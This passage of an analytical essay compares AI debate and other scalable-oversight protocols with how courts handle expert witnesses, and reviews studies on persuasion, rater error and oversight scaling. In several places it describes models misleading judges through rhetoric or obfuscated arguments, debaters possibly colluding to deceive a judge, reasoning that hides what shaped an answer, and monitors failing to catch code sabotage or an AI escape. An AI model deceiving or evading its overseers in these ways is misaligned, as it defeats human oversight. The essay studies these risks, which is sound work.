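Panels of AI judges produced less encouraging results. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0% after discussion. Judges in the minority tended to give way to the majority, whether or not the majority was right. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion, but these judges also had different demographic personas, so it is unclear which kind of diversity helped. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference to final accuracy, as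 one might expect if the judges make the same mistakes.

### When the judge is another model

AI judges do much of the rating, and in Carro and colleagues' experiments, an opponent usually didn't help them. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before hearing any argument and 79% after a debate. With a consultancy, its accuracy fell from 84% to 77%. The researchers compared debate directly with consultancy here and found no difference in final accuracy. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 85% to 90%, while three other commercial models showed no significant change. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

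One explanation is that the AI judges had probably learned most of the facts in training, so they had little to learn from the debate and might be misled by it. The small open models also tended to favour whichever side argued first, which limits how much an opponent can help. Llama-3.1-8B judged each debate in both orders and was right 83% of the time when the correct side came first, but only 42% when it came second.

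Elasky and colleagues got better results from a different arrangement. One model, the proposer, solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defends its solution. A second model, the critic, decides whether to agree. A weaker model, which can see the whole problem, then judges whether the solution is correct. Because the critic may agree, it resembles the outside adviser that the surveillance court can appoint more than it resembles a defence lawyer.

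They compared this arrangement with consultancy, which leaves out the critic, using five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. Debate helped significantly in three pairings and showed no effect in the other two. The gains were between 14 and 16 points on a 100-point score. This score gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. In one of the three pairings where debate helped, a simpler prompt for the judge cut the gain from 14 points to about 7.

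Where debate helped, it reduced false positives by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points without making judges reject noticeably more correct answers. This reduction is useful because rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model to repeat it. But the benefit depends on the judge's initial false positive rate. The earlier rater approved 85% of wrong answers, so only about 51% of the approved answers were correct. If a critic cut that 85% to 75%, the share of approved answers that were correct would rise to about 55%. The same cut would raise that share much more for a judge who started with few false positives.

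Two conditions separated the pairings that benefited from those that didn't:

1. The critic was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge who saw only the problem and the solution.
2. The judge checked the critic's objections and did not merely summarise them.

In one unsuccessful pairing, the researchers reviewed correct verdicts by the judge and found that it had worked through the solution itself in 67% to 82% of them when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one. With a critic present, the judge seems to have relied on reporting what the critic said. Both conditions were unmet in the same two pairings, so these five pairings can't show whether meeting only one would be enough.

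When a person rates superhuman outputs, the first condition looks easy to meet and the second looks hard. A capable critic will usually be better than the rater at spotting a bad structural analysis. But if the critic objects that the analysis treats a flexible joint as rigid, the rater has to find out whether that is true and whether it matters. The successful judges could check such objections, for instance by working through a counterexample to a program. A rater who can't may have to go by which system sounds more trustworthy.

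Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairings, removing the later rebuttals left the verdict unchanged in 94% to 99% of cases. Adding a second consultant on the programming tasks did not close the gap with debate, which suggests that the critic's independent check mattered more than the additional argument. A developer might therefore get most of the benefit of an opponent from one independent critique, without a trial-like exchange. The experiments used AI judges and tasks with checkable answers, and nobody yet knows whether the result holds when people judge a research plan.

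### Rhetoric in a two-sided debate

A judge who can't check the arguments may respond to how they sound. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with four detective stories whose culprits were known. In each debate, one AI system accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The 369 participants read the debate but not the story, then named the side they thought was accusing the right person, with a small bonus for a correct answer.

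The researchers gave one side a rhetorical advantage in 64 of the 68 debates. They had that side tie its later arguments to the opening facts, commit a logical fallacy, use professional-sounding jargon or write at greater length. They gave the advantage sometimes to the side accusing the culprit and sometimes to the other side, to separate the effect of rhetoric from the effect of being right. Overall, the rhetoric shifted verdicts towards the side using it by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

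These figures probably overstate what a random piece of rhetoric would do. Before showing participants a manipulated debate, the researchers tested it on six AI judges. They kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the side with the rhetoric and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6 points may therefore be too high an estimate for rhetoric that a model writes unprompted, but the figure is more useful as a warning about a model that can try many versions and keep the effective ones.

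The opponent also had no chance to respond to the manipulation. To create a manipulated debate, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals and left the other side's text unchanged. In a live debate, the opponent could tell the judge that the jargon adds nothing or that an inference doesn't follow, which might remove some of the effect. A little evidence suggests that noticing the rhetoric helps. The 88 participants who later identified the side with the rhetoric had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others, but they were no better at finding the culprit.

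Without added rhetoric, 71% of participants chose the side that spoke first. That share was 67% when the first speaker had the rhetoric and 50% when the second speaker did. The 8.6-point estimate is half the difference between the last two figures. On these numbers, rhetoric helped the second speaker a good deal but, oddly, not the first. However, only 72 people judged the debates without added rhetoric.

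Liu and colleagues also report a large advantage for the first speaker. Participants were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% of the time when the innocent suspect's accuser did. But the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two stories and always second in the other two, so the gap could exist because the two stories where that accuser went first were easier to solve.

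More troubling, people who judged the unaltered debates identified the culprit only about 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Having an opponent may still have helped, because the researchers had no group that judged without a debate and deliberately made the choice difficult by using the innocent suspect whom earlier readers of each mystery had most often blamed. The most confident participants were right less than half the time, unlike those in Carro and colleagues' study. A developer who wanted to keep only the confident ratings would first have to test whether confidence predicts accuracy on the task in question.

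None of this distinguishes AI debate from a trial as sharply as the paper's title might suggest. Lawyers also use jargon and repetition, and Liu and colleagues cite research in which even trained judges were susceptible to anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first figure or account they hear. If rhetoric sways jurors about as much as it sways judges of AI debates, both procedures share the weakness, and trials can still serve as a precedent for AI debate, provided that courts work well enough despite it.

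### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An opponent can't expose a flaw that it can't find. In 2020, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described how a debater could exploit this with an obfuscated argument. Suppose a model defends a false conclusion about the bridge with a calculation of 100 steps, each of which looks reasonable. The opponent has good reason to think that the conclusion, and therefore at least one step, is wrong, but it can't tell which step. If it picks one at random for the judge to examine, it may have only a 1% chance of hitting the flaw. Rejecting every long argument wouldn't solve the problem, because the judge would also reject correct calculations, which look much the same. A trial has the same weakness, since a cross-examiner who can't find the bad step can't show it to the jury.

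Obfuscated arguments undermine the hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute. The original theory of debate assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power, so the honest one could always find the flaw in a false argument. Real models can't always find it, and producing an obfuscated argument may take far less work than refuting it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a debate between two AI systems, a prover and an estimator. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator states how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks an estimate it considers too high or too low, and they argue about that claim in the same way until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

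The estimator no longer has to say where the flaw is. If it suspects an error somewhere in the 100 steps, it can give each step a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are right is then about 37%. To defend the conclusion, the prover has to show that particular estimates are too low, which is difficult if it doesn't know where the flaw is either.

But raising each estimate from 99% to 99.9% would raise the chance that the whole calculation is right from 37% to about 90%. No human judge could reliably tell which of those two estimates is right for a single step. The method therefore needs a property called stability, meaning that small errors in judging the smaller claims must not change the judgment of the large one. A long calculation in which every step has to be right is very unstable.

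*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) identifies two further limits. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the debaters could still be dishonest on a small fraction of them. The estimator's winning strategy may also depend in a complicated way on what the prover does, which would make it harder to learn. The paper's method removes both limits for the same class of stable problems.

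They illustrate it with a claim that is true if most of the published papers on a subject correctly support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and the first debater counts 66 in favour. If the claim is false, at most 49 really support it, so at least 17 of the 66 are misdescribed or mistaken. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of finding a bad one. If the first debater had counted only 50 in favour, a single bad paper could overturn the result, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. Li and colleagues let the opponent win outright by showing that an argument is this fragile.

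Under that rule, a true conclusion also loses if only a fragile argument can support it. Checking can also take many debates. If each smaller claim rests on more papers in the same way, and the opponent has a one in four chance of picking a flawed claim at each of three levels, a single debate reaches a false claim at the bottom one time in 64. It would take nearly 150 debates to have a 90% chance of finding one, which is still far less work than examining all of the almost one million claims. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better on such problems unless it assumes more about how human judgment works.

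Both proposals are mathematical, and both assume that the person at the end judges the simple claims correctly. That assumption fails if jargon can sway the judge. In practice, the answer about the bridge should rest on several independent lines of evidence, such as the calculation, the cracked metal and the truck records, so that an error in any one of them wouldn't change it.

### Letting the two sides settle it

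*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes an idea from human mediation: if judges struggle to follow an argument between experts, the experts might try to resolve it first. Two AI consultants who have given different answers look for the crux, the premise or step on which they differ. After each exchange, either may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker AI judge then reads the discussion and decides. In the debates used for comparison, each consultant has to defend its original answer throughout.

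The researchers used 620 difficult exam questions on which the two consultants had disagreed and one was right. Without help, the judges answered about 20% correctly. Their accuracy averaged 49.2% after a debate and 62.1% after a cooperative discussion, across 12 combinations of models and question sets. The researchers compared judges of different strengths for only one pair of consultants. With that pair, the weakest judges scored an average of 6.3 points higher after cooperation than after debate, while the stronger judges did slightly better after debate.

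The judge hardly took part, so this result is less encouraging than it looks for raters, who would be the weak judges in any contest between superhuman systems. When the consultants agreed, one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. A judge who ignored the discussion and always sided with the stronger consultant would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than with the cooperative method, although a real judge might not know which consultant was stronger. A judge given independent arguments from both consultants, with no exchange between them, was right 57.0% of the time, which also beat debate.

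Cooperation removes the protection that an opponent is supposed to provide. When the consultants agreed on the wrong answer, as they sometimes did, nobody was left to object. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants are honestly looking for the truth, and accept that both methods are vulnerable if they aren't. English civil courts can also order opposing experts to meet and state where they agree and why they differ. But the experts' agreement doesn't bind the parties unless the parties accept it, and the experts know that a false statement to the court can end their careers.

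## What restrains an expert witness and what restrains a model

An engineer who lies in court can lose a career, a threat that doesn't apply to an AI model. American courts also have a judge screen expert testimony before the jury hears it, require witnesses to swear to tell the truth, and let the opposing lawyer question them. Experts are also human, with abilities not far beyond those of others in their profession. If jurors cope with experts because of these restraints, their record is little reassurance to someone rating a model that lacks them. But the restraints are weaker in practice than in theory, and developers can question a model in ways that no court can question a witness.

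### What the judge keeps from the jury

Federal courts screen experts under Rule 702, *Testimony by Expert Witnesses*. The party calling the expert has to show that each of these statements is more likely true than not:

1. The expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact.
2. The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
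4. The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

An engineer who puts unmeasured truck weights into a standard stress calculation could meet the third condition but fail the second. The Supreme Court made judges the gatekeepers in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) and extended that role to all expert testimony in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) (official notes, GovInfo, 2023). In *Daubert*, the Court suggested that judges ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong and how widely the field accepts it.

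Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence of any kind if the danger of misleading the jury, confusing the issues or needlessly repeating points substantially outweighs its value as proof. Photographs of a driver killed in the bridge collapse, for example, might sway jurors without showing anything about the weld.

The weakness of both rules is that the judge is seldom an engineer either. Many courts also wrongly left it to jurors to decide whether an expert's opinion had a sufficient basis. Carlton Fields' *Federal Rule Amendment Clarifies Requirements for Admitting Expert Testimony* gives this as one reason the rule makers amended Rule 702 in December 2023. Another law firm's commentary, RumbergerKirk's *No Sea Changes to See Here in 2023 Amendment to Rule 702*, says courts still misapply the rule, although one of its examples is a decision from 2006.

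The FBI's hair comparisons show how much unsupported testimony can get past a gatekeeper. For decades, FBI examiners testified about whether hairs from crime scenes resembled a defendant's. In 2015, the FBI reported on 268 trials in which this testimony had helped the prosecution, and found scientifically unsupported statements in 257 of them. Under the 2023 committee notes, as summarised by JD Supra, forensic experts should not claim 100% certainty for a subjective method.

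Courts have not settled how to screen machine-generated evidence offered without a human expert. A proposed Rule 707, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would apply the four conditions of Rule 702 to such evidence. Critics objected that it was too broad, and the committee sent it back for further study in June 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put any version at least three years from taking effect. The precedent that defenders of AI rating cite is therefore almost entirely about human experts.

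### Oath, questions and reputation

Before testifying, a witness swears or affirms to tell the truth, and a lie can bring up to five years in prison under the general federal perjury law. But an expert's foolish opinion isn't perjury if the expert sincerely holds it, and it is hard for a prosecutor to prove that the expert doesn't.

A true but misleading answer isn't perjury either. At a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston truthfully answered that his company had once had one, but didn't mention that he had also had one himself. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned his perjury conviction, reasoning that the lawyer should have noticed the evasion and asked again.

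The oath therefore depends heavily on cross-examination. The opposing lawyer can ask who is paying the expert, what the expert wrote about similar bridges, and which facts would change the conclusion. This works best when another engineer suggests the questions to the lawyer. Even then, a witness who is sincerely mistaken may sound as confident as one who is right. The FBI's hair examiners testified under oath and could be cross-examined, but neither safeguard prevented their overstatements.

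Reputation restrains experts who hope to testify again, since opposing lawyers in later cases can quote their testimony. But the lawyers who hire experts want favourable testimony, so a reputation for giving it can be worth money. Experts may also favour their own side without noticing, and fear of punishment can't do much about a bias they don't know they have. Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk. They told some that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to give higher scores, and the gap was larger on the test that left more room for judgement.

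None of these penalties acts on a model as it does on a person. A model can't go to prison, and an oath in its output is just more text. If a model produces a falsehood, the developer can retrain it, but only after somebody notices the falsehood. Fines and lawsuits may make the developer more careful about what it releases, but they don't give the rater any assurance about a particular answer.

### Rules of evidence for AI debate

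Admissibility rules carry over to AI models more easily than penalties do, because they limit what the judge sees and don't depend on what the witness fears. Evidence law might also guide the design of AI debate. Trials are high-stakes debates, and courts have had a long time to learn which arguments mislead juries. Jurors may generally hear anything relevant, and many of the exceptions exist because people predictably give certain kinds of evidence too much weight. A developer could train AI debaters to avoid the corresponding arguments, or a mediator could remove them before the judge reads the debate.

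One objection is that the rules evolved to serve a legal system that has purposes besides truth, and that the people who wrote them may have been wrong about what misleads people. Suppose the owner installs truck scales when the bridge reopens. Jurors might reasonably take this as a hint that overweight trucks had been a problem, but Federal Rule 407 generally bars using such improvements as proof of fault, partly so that owners won't hesitate to make them. Attorney–client privilege also hides relevant facts to protect a relationship. The reply is that these are exceptions, that courts interpret privileges narrowly, and that the law pursues most of its other aims through other rules, such as deadlines for filing lawsuits.

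The reply seems right about most of evidence law, and developers don't have to copy all of it. For example, they have no reason to let a model withhold its working notes as privileged. The harder problem is that rules written for human advocates cover only the weaknesses people have already noticed. A mediator could delete jargon, which may have swayed judges in the detective-story debates, but a model that tries thousands of arguments may find a persuasive one that no rule covers.

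Rule 702 would also be hard to apply in full to a superhuman model. A developer can measure the model's error rate on questions with known answers, and can do this much more thoroughly than a court can for a human engineer. But that rate may not hold for questions nobody can check. Peer review and general acceptance don't help if no human peers can follow the method.

### Copying and resetting the witness

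A court has only one engineer to question, and if a lawyer asks the same question twice, the engineer remembers the first answer and can repeat it. A developer can make 100 copies of a model and ask each one separately. If 60 copies blame the weld and 40 blame the trucks, the rater learns that the question was closer than the model's confident report suggested.

The developer can also change only one fact in a case file. Murrie and colleagues had to recruit 108 experts and mislead them about who employed them to find out whether the employer affected their scores. The developer can submit the bridge file to a model twice, once naming the owner as the client and once naming the builder. If the diagnosis changes with the client, something besides engineering is affecting it. Matching diagnoses would be less informative, because a model can repeat its mistakes and a capable one might recognise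 the test.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the developer can read it. The reasoning might show that the truck weights were a guess, but it can leave out what led to the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put hints in questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time. Newer models may do better or worse, so a developer would have to repeat the test on each one.

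The developer has these powers. A rater who receives a finished answer benefits from them only if the developer runs the tests and passes on the results.

### Cross-examination by snapshot

Copying a model might also help with systematic errors, which human judges make in the same direction every time. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate, proposed a way to do this in a 2025 post for UK AISI. His proposal assumes that human judges are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones.

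In the proposed debate, an AI system called Alice defends a claim and another, Bob, attacks it. Bob may replace the human answers to questions on which he says people can't be trusted, up to a fraction ε of all questions. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins only if she has an argument that holds no matter which fraction ε of the human answers is wrong.

Bob would have to announce a decision about every question that could ever come up, and that list would be impossibly long. The protocol uses a saved copy of Bob in its place:

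1. The debaters receive the question.
2. The system saves a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff.
3. To find out whether Bob rejects human judgement on some smaller question, the system asks Cliff, then resets Cliff to the snapshot so that it has no memory of having answered.
4. The system tests Cliff on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. If ε is 1%, Cliff should reject about 100 or fewer out of 10,000.
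5. Alice and Bob debate. Whenever they reach a question for a human, the human's answer stands unless Cliff rejects the question, in which case Bob supplies the answer.

Bob can't base his choice of which human answers to reject on how the debate is going, because Cliff's decisions come from a copy made earlier. The closest thing in a court case is a deposition, in which a witness answers questions under oath before the trial and the lawyer can quote the answers if the story changes. But a witness remembers the deposition and can prepare a story consistent with it, whereas Cliff can't adjust one answer to fit another.

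The proposal depends on which questions the developer samples in step 4. Human judges might be reliable on the questions people ordinarily ask but unreliable on the strange questions that trained debaters steer towards. Suppose a judge gets every question about vibration wrong and every other question right. If vibration accounts for 1% of ordinary engineering questions, the judge is right 99% of the time in ordinary use. In a debate where half the questions concern vibration, the judge will get half the questions wrong.

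Neither way of sampling fully solves this. If the developer samples the debate's own questions, Bob can reject only 1% of them, although half of the human answers are wrong. If the developer samples ordinary questions, Bob can reject every question about vibration. But he could instead use his allowance to reject every question about this bridge, since those are also a tiny share of ordinary questions. Alice might then lose even when she is right. A commenter on the post raised a version of this worry. Irving points out that a developer can always observe which questions trained debaters produce, but may not know the ordinary mix of questions.

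Another commenter asked how anyone could measure ε when the correct answers are unknown. One suggestion is to give a sample of the questions to larger teams of experts with more time and see how often they disagree with the ordinary judges. Another is to raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it slightly, which bases the safety margin on keeping the system useful rather than on how often people are wrong. The protocol is still theoretical, and it also requires Bob to have worked out its objections before the debate starts, which could be very hard.

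### A persuader beyond the human range

Courts have never needed a rule about how clever a witness may be, because the other side can usually find an engineer of similar ability and jurors have met confident experts before. Jurors' success with human engineers might extend to a superhuman model, but trials provide very little evidence of this because none has involved a witness far beyond any human's ability.

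AI models already have an advantage at persuasion in some settings. The largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, December 2025), had 76,977 participants in the UK. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a model instructed to persuade them. On average, the models moved opinion by 9.4 points relative to a control group. The most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move it by an estimated 15.9 points. With that combination, the share of a model's claims that were inaccurate rose from 16% to 30%, and the number of claims per conversation rose from 5.6 to 22.5. Inaccurate claims therefore increased from about one per conversation to almost seven.

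The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. UK AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that models may run out of reliable facts as they pack more claims into a conversation. A perfectly effective oath might therefore remove the false claims but leave most of the model's persuasive power.

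*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but the models still moved opinion by 4.6 points more. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants' suspicion that a persuader had lied had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

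This makes a length limit, like the one in Carro and colleagues' debates, look like one of the more useful restraints to borrow from courts, which restrict time and repetition. But a short limit can also cut the calculation that a correct answer needs.

Some people doubt that these results matter outside the laboratory. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, calls the experiments contrived and places AI persuasion in general between the median person and the median professional. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects have not appeared in the real world. These are good reasons to doubt predictions about elections, but weaker reasons to doubt that the results apply to rating, because a rater is much like a participant in these studies, paid to read what a model writes and give an opinion within minutes. The effect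 may fade later, as most of it did in the 2026 study, but that hardly matters to the developer.

The studies are also limited because they measured changes in political opinion, often on matters with no correct answer, rather than how often people approved false statements. Raters usually read a finished answer rather than talk with the model, and in the 2025 study a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message.

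Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate directly how oversight suffers as the gap in ability grows. They had AI models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or see through an opponent. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. A 400-point lead means that people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 10 times in 11. The researchers fitted lines relating general ability to skill in each game, then used them to project the overseer's chance of success across a 400-point gap:

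| Game | The overseer's task | Projected success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers identify a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses in the debate game is right 50% of the time, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing. The projections are also somewhat optimistic, because they allow a chain of overseers in which each model, once trusted, oversees a slightly stronger one. But they extend straight lines fitted to older models that were playing roles, and all the overseers were AI models. The projections are therefore better evidence that success tends to fall as the gap grows than of how far it would fall for human raters.

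A wider gap may also strengthen an honest opponent. In the debate game, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge, since their opponents had improved as well. If that pattern holds, the judge's chance of being right in a single debate depends on the judge's ability and hardly at all on how far ahead the debaters are. Similarly, Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts in debates with hidden texts.

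The reply gives some reason to hope that debate won't get worse as models improve, but a weak judge who starts near 50% may stay there. The reply also requires the two sides to remain opponents, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. They also warn that models may argue better for some positions whether or not those positions are true. The argument doesn't apply to ordinary rating, because a better model gives more persuasive answers without giving the rater a better critic.

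## One careful verdict or thousands of quick ratings

A rater with no critic to help could still spend longer on each answer, and a developer could ask many raters instead of one. The usual contrast between a jury reaching one careful verdict on something important and raters making thousands of quick decisions that hardly matter combines four things that can vary separately: the time spent on each decision, its stakes, the number of decisions and the number of people making each one. In American asylum courts, for example, one judge works quickly through hundreds of cases a year, and each decision may determine whether somebody is deported.

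| | Civil jury trial | Rating of AI outputs | US asylum hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Usually days | Usually minutes, sometimes hours | Usually hours |
| Stakes per decision | High for the parties | Tiny effect on the model | Very high for the applicant |
| Decisions per person | Usually one | Dozens to thousands | Hundreds a year |
| People per decision | 6 to 12 | Often one, sometimes several | One |

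### What goes into a verdict and a rating

If the bridge trial has 12 jurors and lasts five days, with six hours in court each day, the jurors will spend a combined 360 hours listening before they deliberate. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), expert raters spent about 242 hours on roughly 3,000 judgments of AI outputs. That is just under five minutes each, although the researchers had suggested a limit of 20. The jury would spend about 50% more time on one verdict than the experts spent on all their judgments.

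Harder comparisons take a little longer. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took 419 seconds (about seven minutes) to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question. That is enough time to read both answers carefully, but not to redo a structural calculation.

Some AI training work is much slower than quick rating. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about people who train AI, describes a project at Mercor, a company that sells training data. Workers spent hours on each task, writing a question, an ideal answer and a detailed rubric for judging other answers. Their job is more like that of the judge who writes the jury's instructions than that of a juror, because an AI model may use one worker's rubric to grade many outputs.

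Pay varies even more than time. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey by a tech workers' union and an advocacy group, found a median wage of $15 an hour among 160 American data workers. The organisers recruited through social media and workers' own networks, and some respondents rated search results rather than AI models. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a commercial job board, showed a median advertised rate of $50 an hour in December 2026, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports $400 an hour for attorneys. American federal courts pay jurors $50 a day, so higher pay wouldn't explain any extra care jurors take compared with raters.

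Deadlines could make ratings less accurate. Courts don't normally give a jury a deadline for its verdict, but more than half of the surveyed workers who had an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. In addition, 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

Extra time helps only if the judge can use it. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small AI models as judges of other models' answers, with verdicts given either in a few words or after long reasoning. Of the 13 models that could do both, 8 were more accurate on maths when they answered quickly, and 8 were more accurate on general questions when they reasoned first. One gained 23 percentage points from reasoning on a test of common sense. But these judges had the correct answer in front of them, and comparing two numbers takes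 no deliberation. The bridge rater has no correct answer to compare with, so a quick rating is more likely to miss something.

A large collection of ratings can also have far fewer people judging each output than the 12 on a jury. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares several public collections. In one, PRISM, a single participant rated each conversation. In another, MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two experts compared each pair of answers, and the two experts disagreed about half the time.

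### Why large numbers help

If 60% of people would prefer answer A to answer B, a single rater chosen at random has a 40% chance of picking B. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the standard result that if a share *p* of people prefer an answer and *m* raters judge it independently, the variance of the observed share is *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. With 100 raters, the estimate of 60% will typically be off by about five percentage points, and with 10,000 by about half a point. Adding raters brings the estimate closer to what people prefer, which is useful only if they tend to prefer correct answers.

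Even if each output gets only one rating, a reward model can average out errors because it learns from patterns across many outputs. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how many errors it can tolerate by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of Anthropic's public collection of 160,800 comparisons and training reward models on the result. When 10% of the labels were wrong, the smaller of two models agreed with human choices on new pairs only 0.9 percentage points less often. The average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and the larger model's gap halved at about 33%.

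Courts can't tolerate random errors this way. If one verdict in ten were wrong at random, the correct verdicts would do nothing for the people who were wrongly judged. Rating has an advantage here, because a rater's occasional mistake is much less serious than a jury's.

The advantage depends on which labels are wrong. Wu also chose which 30% of the labels to swap. Swapping the pairs with the clearest differences did little damage to the reward model, but swapping the closest pairs nearly destroyed its ability to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. Human raters presumably make most of their mistakes on close pairs.

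### Condorcet's theorem

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that if voters decide independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, a majority becomes more accurate as the group grows and approaches certainty. When each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 3 is right about 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

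If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the theorem implies that adding voters makes the majority less accurate, and a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this pattern in an experiment that varied how often the target appeared. Crowds mostly made fewer errors than individuals, but at the two most extreme rates, errors became more frequent as the crowd grew. People tend to overlook rare things. Wrong answers become rarer as a model improves, so raters may get worse at spotting them, and adding raters wouldn't help.

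Independence is usually the harder condition to meet. Suppose that each of K judges makes errors with variance σ², and that any two judges' errors have correlation r. The variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

For *n* independent judges it would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges who would be equally informative:

*n* = K / (1 + (K − 1)r)

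With r = 0.2, 12 judges count as 3.75 independent judges and 1,000 count as about 5. No panel can count as more than 1/r, which is 5 here. A 12-person jury would therefore provide about three-quarters of the independent information that 1,000 equally correlated raters could. Jurors' errors are surely correlated too, since they hear the same lawyers and then talk to each other, so a jury shouldn't count as 12 independent opinions either.

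Raters who never talk to each other will still make correlated errors if the same questions mislead most of them. Suppose 80% of questions are ordinary, and each rater gets them right 90% of the time. The other 20% are tricky, perhaps because the wrong answer sounds better, and each rater gets them right only 40% of the time. Overall, a single rater is right 80% of the time, and the correlation between two raters' errors is 0.25. A majority of 1,001 raters would also be right 80% of the time, because it would get nearly every ordinary question right and nearly every tricky one wrong. Voting improves accuracy on the ordinary questions but makes errors on the tricky ones almost certain, a danger Voudouris pointed out for juries of debate judges.

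The formula would count those 1,001 raters as about four independent ones. That number measures how much independent information the panel provides, and doesn't predict how often a majority will be right. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) warns against taking it to mean that the panel does better than a single rater.

### How correlated real judges are

Hossain and colleagues measured the correlation for AI judges choosing between two answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured it on three sets of questions about what follows from a short text or what best explains it. Kohli also estimated how much independent information ten human labels contained.

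| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Leading models from three companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 |
| People (Kohli) | 10 | 0.08–0.16, implied by the next column | 4.0–5.8 |

Agreement among AI judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. On one of Kohli's sets, all nine judges agreed on about a third of the questions and were wrong on 9% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%.

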